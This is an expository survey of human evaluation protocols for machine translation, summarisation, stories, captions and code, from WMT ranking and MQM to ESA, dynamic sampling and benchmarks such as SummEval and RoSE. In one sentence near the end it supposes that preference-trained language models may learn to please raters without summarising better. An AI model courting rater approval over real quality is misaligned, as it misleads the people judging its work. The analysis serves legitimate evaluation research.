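In 2007, researchers proposed that raters should only decide which translation of a sentence was better. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) recount in *Error Span Annotation* that this took less effort than scoring adequacy and fluency, and that raters agreed with each other more. WMT adopted the idea in 2008, asking raters to rank several systems' translations of the same source sentence.

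If the bridge sentence appears beside a correct translation and the string "Council the old bridge May for car", it comes second, with one win and one loss. Against two garbled rivals it would come first, even though it would still send drivers to a closed bridge. Because a rank depends on the competition, it can't show whether a translation is fit to publish or whether this year's systems are better than last year's. Averaging the ranks is also unfair to a system that happened to be compared with strong rivals. Researchers tried to correct for this with statistical models such as TrueSkill, a method for rating video-game players that gives more credit for beating a strong opponent.

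In 2017 WMT switched to *Direct Assessment*, in which the rater sees one translation at a time and scores it from 0 to 100, mainly for how well it conveys the meaning. Some raters are stricter than others, so WMT also calculates a standardised score:

z = (score − the rater's average score) / the rater's standard deviation

A rater whose scores average 70, with a standard deviation of 20, might give the bridge sentence 40, a z-score of −1.5. A stricter rater with an average of 50 and the same standard deviation would reach the same z-score by giving it 20. In 2022 the organisers added descriptions of the levels on the scale, and agreement between raters rose.

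A single number is quick to collect, but it doesn't show what the rater noticed. Someone who skims the bridge sentence may give it 85 because it reads well, and that score looks the same as a carefully considered 85. Scores for translations into English had a further problem, because WMT's crowd workers rated these translations against a reference translation instead of the source text (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021, *Experts, Errors, and Context*). These scores may share BLEU's bias against correct paraphrases.

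### Counting errors by type and severity

MQM grew out of two European Union research projects that ran from 2012 to 2018. The rater reads the source document and its translation, highlights every error, and gives each one a category and a severity. The categories include accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale (conventions such as the format of names and addresses).

Users adapt the MQM framework, and WMT's tests of metrics have mostly followed the version set by Freitag's team at Google. A major error carries a penalty of 5 points and a minor one 1 point. Purely subjective objections carry no penalty, and minor punctuation errors carry only 0.1 points, since software can easily repair them. A punctuation error that changes the meaning, such as the missing comma in "Let's eat, grandma", counts as major. Raters mark at most five errors per *segment*, usually a sentence or a short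 paragraph. If a segment is too garbled for them to pick out individual errors, it gets a penalty of 25 points, the same as five major errors.

The bridge sentence has a major mistranslation and a minor grammatical error, so its penalty is 5 + 1 = 6. Five awkward phrases would add 5 points, the same as reversing the meaning once. The right weighting depends on what the translation is for, but Freitag and colleagues chose theirs on statistical grounds. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error, and 5 gave the best balance between stable rankings and clear differences between systems.

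### What professional raters changed in the 2020 rankings

WMT's 2020 human scores came from researchers, translators and crowd workers. Freitag's team tested whether professional translators using MQM would rank the same systems in the same order as those scores did. They took 1,418 segments translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English, with ten translations of each, some of them human. For each language pair, six professionals marked errors with the whole document in view, with three of them rating each segment. To separate the effect of the raters from that of the protocol, the team also had crowd workers and a second group of professionals score the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6.

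These are the resulting ranks for English to German:

| Translation | WMT 2020 | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Human P (paraphrase) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2.25 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2.33 |
| Tencent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 2.35 |
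| Huoshan | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2.45 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2.48 |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.99 |

Human P changed rank the most between the two groups of raters. Linguists had produced this translation by rewording an existing reference as much as they could without changing its meaning. WMT's raters ranked it last, while the professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues suspect that less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easy to check against the source. If so, those raters wrongly penalized rewording, as word-matching metrics do.

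WMT had used crowd workers to rate translations from Chinese to English, and had ranked a human translation last of nine. Under MQM, that translation came second of ten, and DiDi, the system that WMT had ranked second, came ninth. WMT's system scores correlated negatively with the MQM scores.

The professionals who used the simple scale produced almost the same rankings as MQM, except that they swapped one pair of neighbouring systems in German and tied one pair in Chinese. Who did the rating therefore affected the system rankings more than whether they marked errors. Marking errors made more difference to the scores of single segments, where the two professional groups had a Kendall correlation of only about 0.5.

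The study's German results are not clear evidence against crowd workers, although the study is often cited as such. Crowd workers using a 0–6 scale ordered 41 of the 45 possible pairs in the table the same way as the MQM scores, while WMT's German raters, who were researchers and translators, matched on 29. This is probably because WMT had only 0.47 usable ratings per segment, on documents that differed from system to system, while the crowd workers rated every segment once. On the Chinese texts, the crowd workers matched on only 27 of 45 pairs, not much better than guessing.

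The professionals also differed in how strictly they marked. On Chinese, the strictest gave an average penalty of 6.27 per segment and the most lenient 3.50. Freitag's team reduced the effect of these differences on the comparison between systems by having each rater judge all ten translations of a document, so that a rater's strictness applied to every system.

The metrics also performed better when compared with MQM scores instead of WMT's. For English to German, their average system-level Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.54 using WMT's scores and 0.88 using MQM. For Chinese to English, it rose from 0.32 to 0.55. Most of the metrics agreed with MQM better than WMT's own human ratings did. Anyone who tested a good metric on the 2020 WMT ratings could therefore have rejected it because of errors in those ratings. But when the team added the extra human translations to the German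 systems, the average Kendall correlation with MQM fell from 0.64 to 0.12, because the metrics did not reflect the higher quality of the human translations.

MQM is expensive because it requires many ratings by trained specialists. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking needs about 950 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. For many smaller languages, there may be no specialists to hire.

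### Marked errors plus an overall score

ESA is a compromise between MQM and Direct Assessment. The rater highlights errors and calls each one major or minor, but doesn't classify them by type. The rater uses a special tag for anything the translation has left out, then scores the segment from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible. A rater who has just marked "open" as a major error is unlikely to give the bridge sentence 85.

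The overall score also avoids two faults of adding up penalties. The first is that longer texts get larger penalties. Under MQM, a segment with two major errors gets 10 penalty points, and a text twice as long with the same error rate gets 20, although its quality is the same. The second is that some errors are counted twice. Kocmi and colleagues describe a system that translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for entering data. The wrong verb also required the wrong auxiliary, so the rater marked two places for a single mistake, though the overall score was a fairly mild 70.

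The researchers compared the protocols on 12 systems and one human translation from WMT's 2023 English-to-German evaluation, with 207 segments from each. A group of bilingual speakers and a group of translators rated the segments with ESA, and ten MQM specialists rated them with MQM. Two months later, some raters repeated the work to test how consistent they were with their earlier ratings. The researchers also planted errors by replacing part of a translation with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense."

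| | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time per segment | 34 s | 49 s |
| Pearson correlation between different raters | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Pearson correlation of raters with themselves after two months | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kendall correlation of raters with themselves after two months | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Planted error led to a worse score | 86% | 78% |
| Rater marked the planted error | 56% | 76% |

The MQM specialists earned twice the hourly wage of the ESA raters, and an ESA rating cost about a third as much as an MQM rating. ESA had higher agreement on most measures. It had some advantage in the comparison of agreement between different raters, because the two ESA groups used the same software and saw the translations in the same order. For MQM, the team compared its own specialists with WMT's earlier ones, who had worked under different conditions.

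Those earlier specialists had marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the new ones marked 0.53 in the same translations. MQM penalties are therefore hard to compare between campaigns, even when the rules are the same. The specialists were also inconsistent about where they marked errors. After two months, a rater's new marks overlapped with the same rater's earlier ones in only 29 per cent of cases.

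The rankings of systems were much steadier. ESA and the new MQM ratings each agreed with WMT's earlier MQM ratings on the order of 74 of the 78 pairs of systems, and Direct Assessment did clearly worse. On single segments, the two ESA groups had Kendall correlations of 0.23 and 0.25 with WMT's MQM scores, and the new MQM ratings had only 0.19. In meta-evaluation, a metric therefore can't be expected to agree closely with one group's scores for single segments when another group of trained people doesn't.

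WMT made ESA its main protocol in 2024. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) describes that year's data as nearly 50,000 outputs rated by professional translators. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation of 60 systems, with ESA used for all but two language pairs, which kept MQM.

### Several translations on one screen

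An ESA rater who judges ten systems reads the same source text ten times. In *Contrastive ESA* (July 2026), Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues proposed showing several translations of a document side by side. The rater reads the source once per screen, and finding an error in one translation helps them notice the same error in the next. The rater still marks errors in each translation and scores it separately, rather than ranking the translations.

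They also changed the scale so that scores go up in steps of five and each band has a description. A translation scores from 85 to 100 if it conveys the complete meaning, reads naturally and needs little or no proofreading. The lowest band, from 0 to 20, is for translations that violate the meaning and are "unusable without complete retranslation", and the bridge sentence could reasonably get 20.

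A small trial tested the new instructions and scale with only one translation on screen. The average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 points under the old ESA to 13.4. Raters took longer, 167 seconds per segment instead of 151, but they also marked more errors.

The main experiment used 97 segments from 38 English documents that WMT had used in 2025, including news articles, social media posts with screenshots, and narrated videos. Each document had ten Japanese translations, nine by machines and one by a professional translator. Two of the ten appeared twice to check whether raters were consistent, which made 12 translations per document. Professional translators rated them one, two, three or four at a time. Each rater saw a given document in only one of these layouts, and a second group of raters repeated all the work.

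| Translations on screen | Time per segment | Difference between raters | Difference within a rater | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 s | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Raters spent 31 per cent less time on each segment with three translations on screen than with one, and their scores were three points closer together. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three at once. The most that raters said they could handle at once ranged from two to four.

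The baseline of 77.8 seconds is for the new protocol with one translation on screen, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the time saved over the old ESA. Raters also marked fewer errors when they saw three translations, which accounts for part of the time they saved. On social media posts, showing two translations at a time saved time, but showing three didn't (55.7 seconds against 55.4). Raters were no more consistent with themselves, and rankings from part of the data were hardly more stable. The drop in disagreement between raters is better supported than the time saving, because the 99 per cent confidence intervals for one and three translations don't overlap.

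Showing translations together could also distort the scores. A rater might examine the leftmost translation most carefully. Zouhar and colleagues shuffled the order and found very little difference in scores across positions. They then compared the scores the same translation received when shown beside different translations. Its score fell by about 0.2 points on average beside similar translations, which is close to nothing, and by about 0.5 beside stronger ones. Estimates of the second drop ranged from 0.2 to 1.4, depending on the layout and on how they measured the strength of the neighbouring translations.

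Half a point is small compared with the gap of nearly 19 points between the best and worst systems, but it is close to the 0.6-point gap between the top two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Algharb, which scored 83.2 and 82.6 with three translations on screen. Neighbours chosen at random affect all systems about equally, so the bias should mostly cancel out. An evaluator who always showed the same systems together couldn't rely on this.

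The professional human translation came third in that layout, with a score of 81.3, and fifth when raters saw one translation at a time. In the 2020 data, professional raters had ranked every human translation above every machine translation.

### WMT26 and the unequal sharing of ratings

WMT (2026) announced contrastive human evaluation for its 2026 round, with 23 language pairs. In earlier years, the organisers had used automatic metrics to drop weak systems before people rated them, relying on the same metrics that the human scores were supposed to test. For 2026, they planned to have people rate every system that wasn't obviously broken. To make this feasible, they used *dynamic sampling*, which gives weaker systems fewer ratings as results come in.

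*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) describes dynamic sampling, in which raters first score every system on a few items, five in the simulations. A program then repeatedly chooses which system to rate next, based on the ranking so far. One rule makes a system's chance of selection proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. With four systems and 1,000 ratings, the leader would get about 480 and the others 240, 160 and 120, instead of 250 each. If an early leader turns out to be worse than it first looked, it drops in the ranking and other systems get more of the ratings.

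A plain average can be misleading when systems have ratings on different items. Suppose system A scores 80 on an easy item and 60 on a hard one, and system B scores 75 on the easy item and hasn't been rated on the hard one. B's average is 75 and A's is 70, even though A did better on the only item they share. The remedy is to estimate the missing score by treating each score as the sum of a system's quality and an item's easiness, plus random noise:

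score = quality of the system + easiness of the item + noise

A's scores suggest that the second item is 20 points harder. B would then score 55 on it and average 65, which puts A ahead.

Zouhar, Kreutzer and their co-workers tested the approach on 290,000 existing ratings from WMT's 2023 to 2025 rounds. They sampled ratings at various budgets and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from the full data, using a version of Kendall's tau that gives the top ranks most weight. Equal sharing averaged 0.924 and the 1/rank rule 0.951. A method that could look up the true ranking while choosing also got 0.951, so the 1/rank rule had little room for improvement. The rule does make the lower ranks less precise. Raters who see mostly good translations may also become stricter over time, which a simulation on old ratings can't show.

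According to the paper, which does not specify the sampling rule, WMT26 used dynamic sampling live. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the organisers' findings as "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

WMT26's data have two unusual features that matter to researchers who test metrics. Weak systems have fewer ratings, so there is less data for testing whether a metric recognises bad translations than for testing it on the best systems. WMT's organisers also planned to have no human reference for many language pairs. Those pairs would have human scores but no references, the reverse of most datasets. For the other pairs, the organisers encouraged translators to produce the reference by correcting machine output.

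### Votes between two answers

Outside translation, researchers who collect human judgments on a large scale mostly ask for comparisons. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous language models and votes for the better one. Voters need no training, guidelines or reference answer, and they supply both the prompts and the labour. They don't have to agree on what a score of 70 means, or even on what makes an answer good. Comparisons therefore suit tasks such as giving advice or telling jokes, which have no accepted list of errors.

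To turn votes into scores, researchers often use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each system a strength θ and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θA − θB)))

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A wins 75 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. The odds are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so the differences in strength are ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. A's lead over C is their sum, 1.50, which gives A an 82 per cent chance of beating C, although no one has compared the two. Chess Elo ratings use the same idea on a larger scale, where winning 75 per cent of the time corresponds to a lead of 191 points.

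The model solves the old WMT problem of unequal opponents, because a win over a strong system raises a system's strength more than a win over a weak one, but it doesn't measure absolute quality. Adding 1 to every strength leaves the predicted chances unchanged, so three excellent systems and three useless ones can have the same strengths. A vote for "The council will open the old bridge to cars since May" over a garbled rival counts as much as a vote for a superb translation over a good one. With contrastive ESA, the false sentence would get 20 however bad its neighbours were, apart from the small bias described above, so an editor would know not to print it.

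A single strength also hides differences between kinds of prompt. If a model wins at poetry and loses at programming, its strength depends on how many visitors ask for poems. Visitors bring their own prompts, so unlike at WMT, the models don't all answer the same items. Developers may also game public voting. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues cite evidence that developers can improve their position by testing models privately on a live platform before choosing which to enter.

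Researchers can still use votes to test an automatic metric or an LLM judge if the platform releases both answers with each vote. They can count how often the metric ranks the voter's choice higher. But if the metric gives both answers 90 out of 100, the vote can't show whether either answer deserved that score.

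## New human scores for neural systems, 2019 to 2025

Summarisation researchers had no equivalent of WMT, which gives translation researchers new human scores every year. DUC's successor, the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), held summarisation rounds from 2008 to 2011 and again in 2014. Researchers kept using the 2008 and 2009 scores to decide which metric to trust, even though newer systems produced better summaries than the ones scored in those years.

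### Metrics that stop agreeing

Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, examined whether researchers could still use the old human scores to choose a metric. On TAC's summaries, five metrics correlated about equally well with the raters' overall scores (Kendall's tau between 0.35 and 0.40). The metrics also mostly agreed with each other, so it made little difference which one a researcher used. Peyrard wanted to know whether they would still agree on better summaries.

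Peyrard used a genetic algorithm to get better summaries without waiting for better systems. The algorithm makes many summaries, keeps those that score highest on a chosen metric, and combines and alters them to make the next batch. This produced 160,523 summaries. Peyrard kept only those that beat LexRank, a standard baseline, on at least one metric, or about 102 per topic. The table shows Kendall's tau between pairs of metrics.

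| Pair of metrics | TAC's rated summaries | High-scoring summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 and JS-2 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-2 and S3 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-WE | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L | 0.53 | −0.19 |

JS-2 compares how often each word pair occurs in the output and the references. ROUGE-WE gives credit for words of similar meaning, and S3 combines other metrics to best fit TAC's human scores. When two metrics rank the same summaries in unrelated orders, at least one must differ greatly from human opinion. TAC's scores aren't enough to identify which, because they cover few summaries of this quality. Peyrard collected no human scores either, and ended by asking for them.

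Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the experiment and gave a different explanation. Metrics agree when a collection contains both terrible and excellent summaries, which are easy to tell apart, but they agree less within any narrow band of quality. For the TAC topics, the tau between ROUGE-2 and BERTScore was 0.66 over the full range of summaries, but 0.24 in the lowest third, 0.38 in the middle third and 0.33 in the top third. High quality is therefore probably not the cause of the disagreement. The practical problem remains, though, because researchers usually compare a new system with others of about the same quality. Both papers conclude that the field needed new human scores.

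### SummEval from start to finish

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2021) built *SummEval*, which became one of the best-known collections of human scores for neural systems. They asked the researchers behind 23 papers from 2017 to 2019 for their systems' summaries of the CNN/Daily Mail test articles, and received 44 sets because many papers had several versions of a system. They used the reference summaries to match each system's summaries to the articles, but this failed for 38 articles whose references were duplicates.

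The ratings cover 100 randomly chosen articles and the outputs of 16 systems. Raters saw an article with five summaries at a time, always including the reference as a common point of comparison, and scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. *Coherence* is how well the sentences form an organised whole, and *consistency* is whether the article supports every statement in the summary. *Fluency* is the quality of the individual sentences, and *relevance* is whether the summary contains the important content and nothing superfluous. The false headline "Cracked bridge will reopen to traffic" would score high on fluency and low on consistency.

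Five crowd workers and three experts scored every summary, producing 12,800 annotations (100 × 16 × 8) of four scores each. The crowd workers had each completed at least 10,000 approved tasks and earned about $12 an hour. The experts had all written about summarisation, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis.

At first, the experts agreed with each other less than the crowd workers did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.49. Fabbri's team considered both too low and gave the experts a second round. An expert whose score was more than two points from another's checked it again if the other two experts were within a point of each other. With scores of 5, 2 and 1, the first expert would recheck, and with 5, 3 and 1, all three would because there is no clear outlier. The second round raised the experts' alpha to 0.71.

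Some of that rise was inevitable because the experts could see each other's first scores. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledged that this could pull scores towards the average, and urged the experts to stay critical and discuss the contested cases. The 0.71 therefore measures agreement among three experts who had seen each other's scores. Three new experts working alone would probably match these scores less closely.

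The crowd workers' average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. One summary, about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace, ended a sentence with "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency because it was badly written but accurate, while the crowd gave it 2.8 and 3.2. Another included the claim that "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover", and the experts marked it down to 2.0 for consistency. The crowd gave it 3.4 for both consistency and fluency. The crowd workers seem to have formed one overall impression of each summary and based all four scores on it, with small variations.

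Fabbri's team therefore used only the expert scores to test the metrics. They gave each metric 11 references per article, ten of them from an earlier study. These are the system-level Kendall correlations for some of the metrics:

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
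| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| chrF (matches sequences of characters) | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| BERTScore | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Average length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

With so few systems, a tau below about 0.35 could easily be chance, and for coherence only chrF exceeds that. This is expected, because a metric that matches short pieces of text doesn't measure whether the sentences follow from one another. The correlations with consistency are high, but the measure in the last row, which is only how much a system copies from the article, predicts consistency better than nearly all the metrics. Systems that copy rarely invent facts, so a metric can do well on consistency by scoring copied text highly, without checking any facts.

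The experts also scored the original CNN/Daily Mail references, which averaged 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance, while BART's summaries averaged 4.18 and 4.25. This is a problem for every metric that uses the references. Some references contained lines such as "click here for the latest manchester united news", and many were incoherent because they were made by joining bullet points.

Human judges rated LEAD-3, a baseline that copies the article's first three sentences, above Bottom-Up, a neural system from 2018, for coherence (4.16 against 2.73), consistency (4.98 against 4.25), fluency (4.94 against 4.42) and relevance (4.14 against 3.38). But Bottom-Up had higher ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores, so a researcher with only the references would have concluded that the neural system was an improvement.

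### Checking facts instead of asking for opinions

Bhandari and colleagues released REALSumm, the source of the Bayern Munich example, in 2020, with scores for 25 systems on 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. They picked articles of varying difficulty. For each of five metrics, they sorted the test set by the systems' average score, split it into five equal groups and drew four articles from each.

As in the Bayern example, REALSumm's raters only checked which of the reference's facts, or *content units*, each summary contained. The idea comes from the Pyramid method of 2004, which uses several references and gives more weight to facts that more of them mention. CNN/Daily Mail has one reference per article, so REALSumm weights every unit equally, and the name of Bayern's manager counts as much as the result. The researchers wrote the units, about 10.5 per reference, and four crowd workers checked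 each summary.

With these scores, Bhandari's team could repeat on newer systems the tests that others had run on TAC's data. Several conclusions changed:

| Question | TAC, 2008 and 2009 | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| Which metrics best compare all the systems? | MoverScore and JS-2 | ROUGE-2 |
| Does ROUGE-2 still agree with people when only the best systems remain? | No | Yes, if all of them copy sentences or all of them write new ones |
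| Which metrics best compare summaries of one article? | MoverScore and JS-2 | The ROUGE metrics |

MoverScore, like BERTScore, compares numerical representations of word meanings. On the 11 systems that copied sentences, its correlation with the content scores was 0.05 at the system level and 0.74 for single summaries. The system-level figure is based on only 11 points, and no metric was significantly better than the others on those systems. The evidence for ROUGE-2 is stronger, because ROUGE-2 significantly outperformed every other metric on the 14 systems that wrote new sentences and on all 25 systems together.

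In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) made the units smaller and the collection larger. Their benchmark, RoSE, breaks each reference into *atomic content units*, each with one fact and just enough context to understand it. The editor's headline from the first section, "Cracked bridge will close to cars in May for repairs", might give four:

- The bridge is cracked.
- The bridge will close to cars.
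- The closure is in May.
- The closure is for repairs.

An output's score is the share of the units it contains:

score = units found in the output / units in the reference

"Drivers lose damaged Mill Lane bridge from 1 May while crews mend it" contains the last three and scores 0.75. "Mill Lane bridge will close to cars" contains one and scores 0.25. "Cracked bridge will reopen to traffic" also scores 0.25, because it mentions the crack and the method does not penalize false claims.

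Longer summaries can include more units, so Liu and colleagues also calculated a score with a penalty for exceeding the reference's length. The systems GSum and BRIO each included about 44 per cent of the units. GSum's summaries averaged 78 words and BRIO's 70, and their scores with the penalty were 35 and 37.

Crowd workers find it easier to check a single fact than to judge a whole summary, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.75 in RoSE, compared with 0.66 in REALSumm and 0.49 among SummEval's crowd workers. RoSE has 22,000 summary scores for 28 systems, based on about 50,000 individual judgments. Its test set has 500 examples each from CNN/Daily Mail, XSum and SamSum (a dataset of chat conversations). The researchers spent over 150 hours on their own part of the annotation.

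The larger sample matters because systems with similar scores are hard to tell apart. *Statistical power* is the chance that a study will detect a real difference. Liu's team found that, for two systems one to two ROUGE-1 points apart, power was about 0.20 with 100 articles and about 0.50 with 500. A typical study with 100 articles would miss about four in five such differences, and even RoSE would miss about half.

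### Two kinds of score that disagree

SummEval's experts judged summaries against the article, while REALSumm and RoSE measure overlap with the reference. Liu and colleagues tested whether these approaches give high scores to the same systems. Crowd workers scored 12 systems' summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 5 in three ways: without seeing the article, against the article, and against the reference. The table gives the system-level Pearson correlations, including those with the length-corrected content units.

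| Ratings | Against the article | Against the reference | Content units | Summary length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the article | 0.93 | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Against the article | – | −0.25 | −0.09 | 0.88 |
| Against the reference | −0.25 | – | 0.76 | −0.55 |

Raters who had the article ranked the systems almost exactly as raters without it did, which suggests that they mostly scored how much they liked the text. They preferred longer summaries, which may be partly justified because a longer summary can cover more of the article. But raters without the article preferred long summaries nearly as strongly, even though they couldn't know what a summary had left out.

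The choice of rating protocol can change whether a metric appears to work. On the same 100 articles, ROUGE-1 had a Kendall correlation of 0.84 with ratings of summaries against the reference and −0.21 with ratings against the article. Liu and colleagues recommend testing reference-based metrics on reference-based human scores. This is a fair test of the metric, but it does not show whether readers would want the summaries that score well on it. The DUC coverage scores had the same limitation twenty years earlier.

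These raters were crowd workers, and their alpha was only 0.22 when they judged against the article. SummEval's experts may have read more carefully, and their scores rose less clearly with length. Length had a tau of 0.16 with relevance and −0.03 with coherence.

### Stories, captions and program code

Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022) collected scores for stories in much the same way. Their paper, *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, introduced HANNA, which has 96 writing prompts, each with one human story and one from each of ten systems. They got three systems' stories from the developers and trained the other seven models themselves. Three crowd workers scored each of the 1,056 stories from 1 to 5 for relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. Their scores varied widely. For example, they gave 5, 2 and 4 for coherence to the human story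 for a prompt about an afterlife in which people must fight every animal they have killed. Human stories averaged 3.76 over all six qualities, while stories from the best system, a version of GPT-2, averaged 2.73. The team also tested 72 automatic metrics. Most had correlations below 0.5 with the human scores of single stories, though they did better at comparing systems. The best predictor of coherence scores was a count of repeated three-word phrases.

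*Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) introduced THumB, which covers 500 photographs, each with captions by four systems and one person. Four of the researchers rated the captions without knowing who had written them. They scored precision (whether the caption is accurate) and recall (whether it covers what matters in the picture) from 1 to 5, with deductions for problems such as bad grammar. A second rater checked the first one's scores. The human captions came first with 4.56, ahead of 4.25 for the best system, mainly because they left out less. BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore ranked the human captions last, and two metrics designed for captions ranked them second to last. In one photograph, a broken fire hydrant sprays water and creates a rainbow. The metric CIDEr gave 139 and 205 to two system captions that left out the rainbow, and 121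 to the human caption that mentioned it. The field's public leaderboard, which uses CIDEr, ranked human captions 250th. The only metrics that gave human captions high scores were two that use the image, and even these put them level with the best system or barely ahead of it.

In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues (2022) had software developers grade generated code from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Twelve developers graded five systems' answers to 472 short Python tasks, and four graded two systems' code for cards in the game Hearthstone. Asked to join the strings "a", "b" and "c", one system answered `set(['a','b','b'])`, which doesn't join anything, but BLEU gave it 48 out of 100 because it resembled the correct code. Five systems give only ten pairs to compare, so the researchers made artificial systems by replacing some of a real system's answers with ones that the developers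 had graded higher or lower. On the Python tasks, no metric could reliably show which of two systems the developers preferred if its scores for them were less than five points apart. On the Hearthstone cards, which all have nearly the same code structure, two points were enough. The artificial systems share most of their answers with a real one, so two unrelated systems might need a larger gap.

### How scored outputs age

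SummEval's newest systems date from 2019, before the language models that people use today. Its scores remain valid for the summaries that the raters read, but they are a poor guide to how a metric will perform on current ones. The experts saw many outputs with repeated phrases, and a count of repeated word pairs correlated with the systems' relevance scores at a tau of −0.46, more strongly than every metric except chrF. Such a count would be nearly useless on fluent outputs that seldom repeat phrases. SummEval can't show how much of a metric's success depends on faults like repetition.

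Researchers keep using old collections because replacements are scarce. *Vision Language Model-based Caption Evaluation Method Leveraging Visual Context Extraction* (2024) presents a new caption metric and tests it on THumB and on three collections from 2013 and 2015. Any machine-written captions in those three date from 2015 or earlier, long before current captioning systems.

Public collections also end up in the training data of language models. Evtikhiev and colleagues had to exclude OpenAI's Codex from the Hearthstone test because it reproduced the reference code from memory. A language model that judges summaries could also have been trained on the human scores it is supposed to match. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) uses RoSE partly because the OpenAI models of the time were very unlikely to have trained on its scores, a reason that gets weaker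 with each new generation of models.

RoSE is easier to extend to new systems than SummEval because its content units come from the references. Raters only have to check a new system's outputs against the existing list. *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (2023) trains models on RoSE's units to do this checking. However, a summary with different but equally good content gets a low score, even when the ratings are new.

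Liu and colleagues saw this when they added GPT-3, an early large language model, which they hadn't trained on CNN/Daily Mail. Crowd workers scored it alongside three older or smaller systems and the references:

| Source of summary | Without the article | Against the article | Against the reference | Content units found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 27% |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 37% |
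| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 43% |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 30% |
| Reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – |

GPT-3 came first when raters judged against the article and last when they judged against the reference. Liu and colleagues suspect that raters generally like GPT-3's writing, since they preferred it even without the article. Developers train such models on people's preferences, so the models may learn to please raters without summarising better. But the low scores in the last two columns don't show that GPT-3 summarised badly, because BART and BRIO had learned from thousands of CNN/Daily Mail highlights which facts the editors tend to choose, while GPT-3 had to select the important facts without that training. SummEval's experts had already judged those highlights to be poor. In the later GUMSum ratings, too, language models mostly scored as well as people or better.

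Human scores for stories by language models depend heavily on who the readers are. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) compared five collections, including HANNA, with a total of 1,471 stories and 101 readers. In one collection, 68 business students preferred film synopses by a small language model to those by average human writers. In another, six literary experts preferred synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron to those by GPT-4. Experts also preferred stories from *The New Yorker* to stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Literature students who compared 12 language models with student writers found the best models at least as good in fluency and coherence, but the student writers better in creativity and humour.

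Marco and colleagues think the readers wanted different things. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotion, and trained a separate model for each reader to predict that reader's preferences from these features. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes and the emotional course of the story. Averaging the two groups' scores would hide this difference, and the average would depend on how many readers the researchers had recruited from each group.

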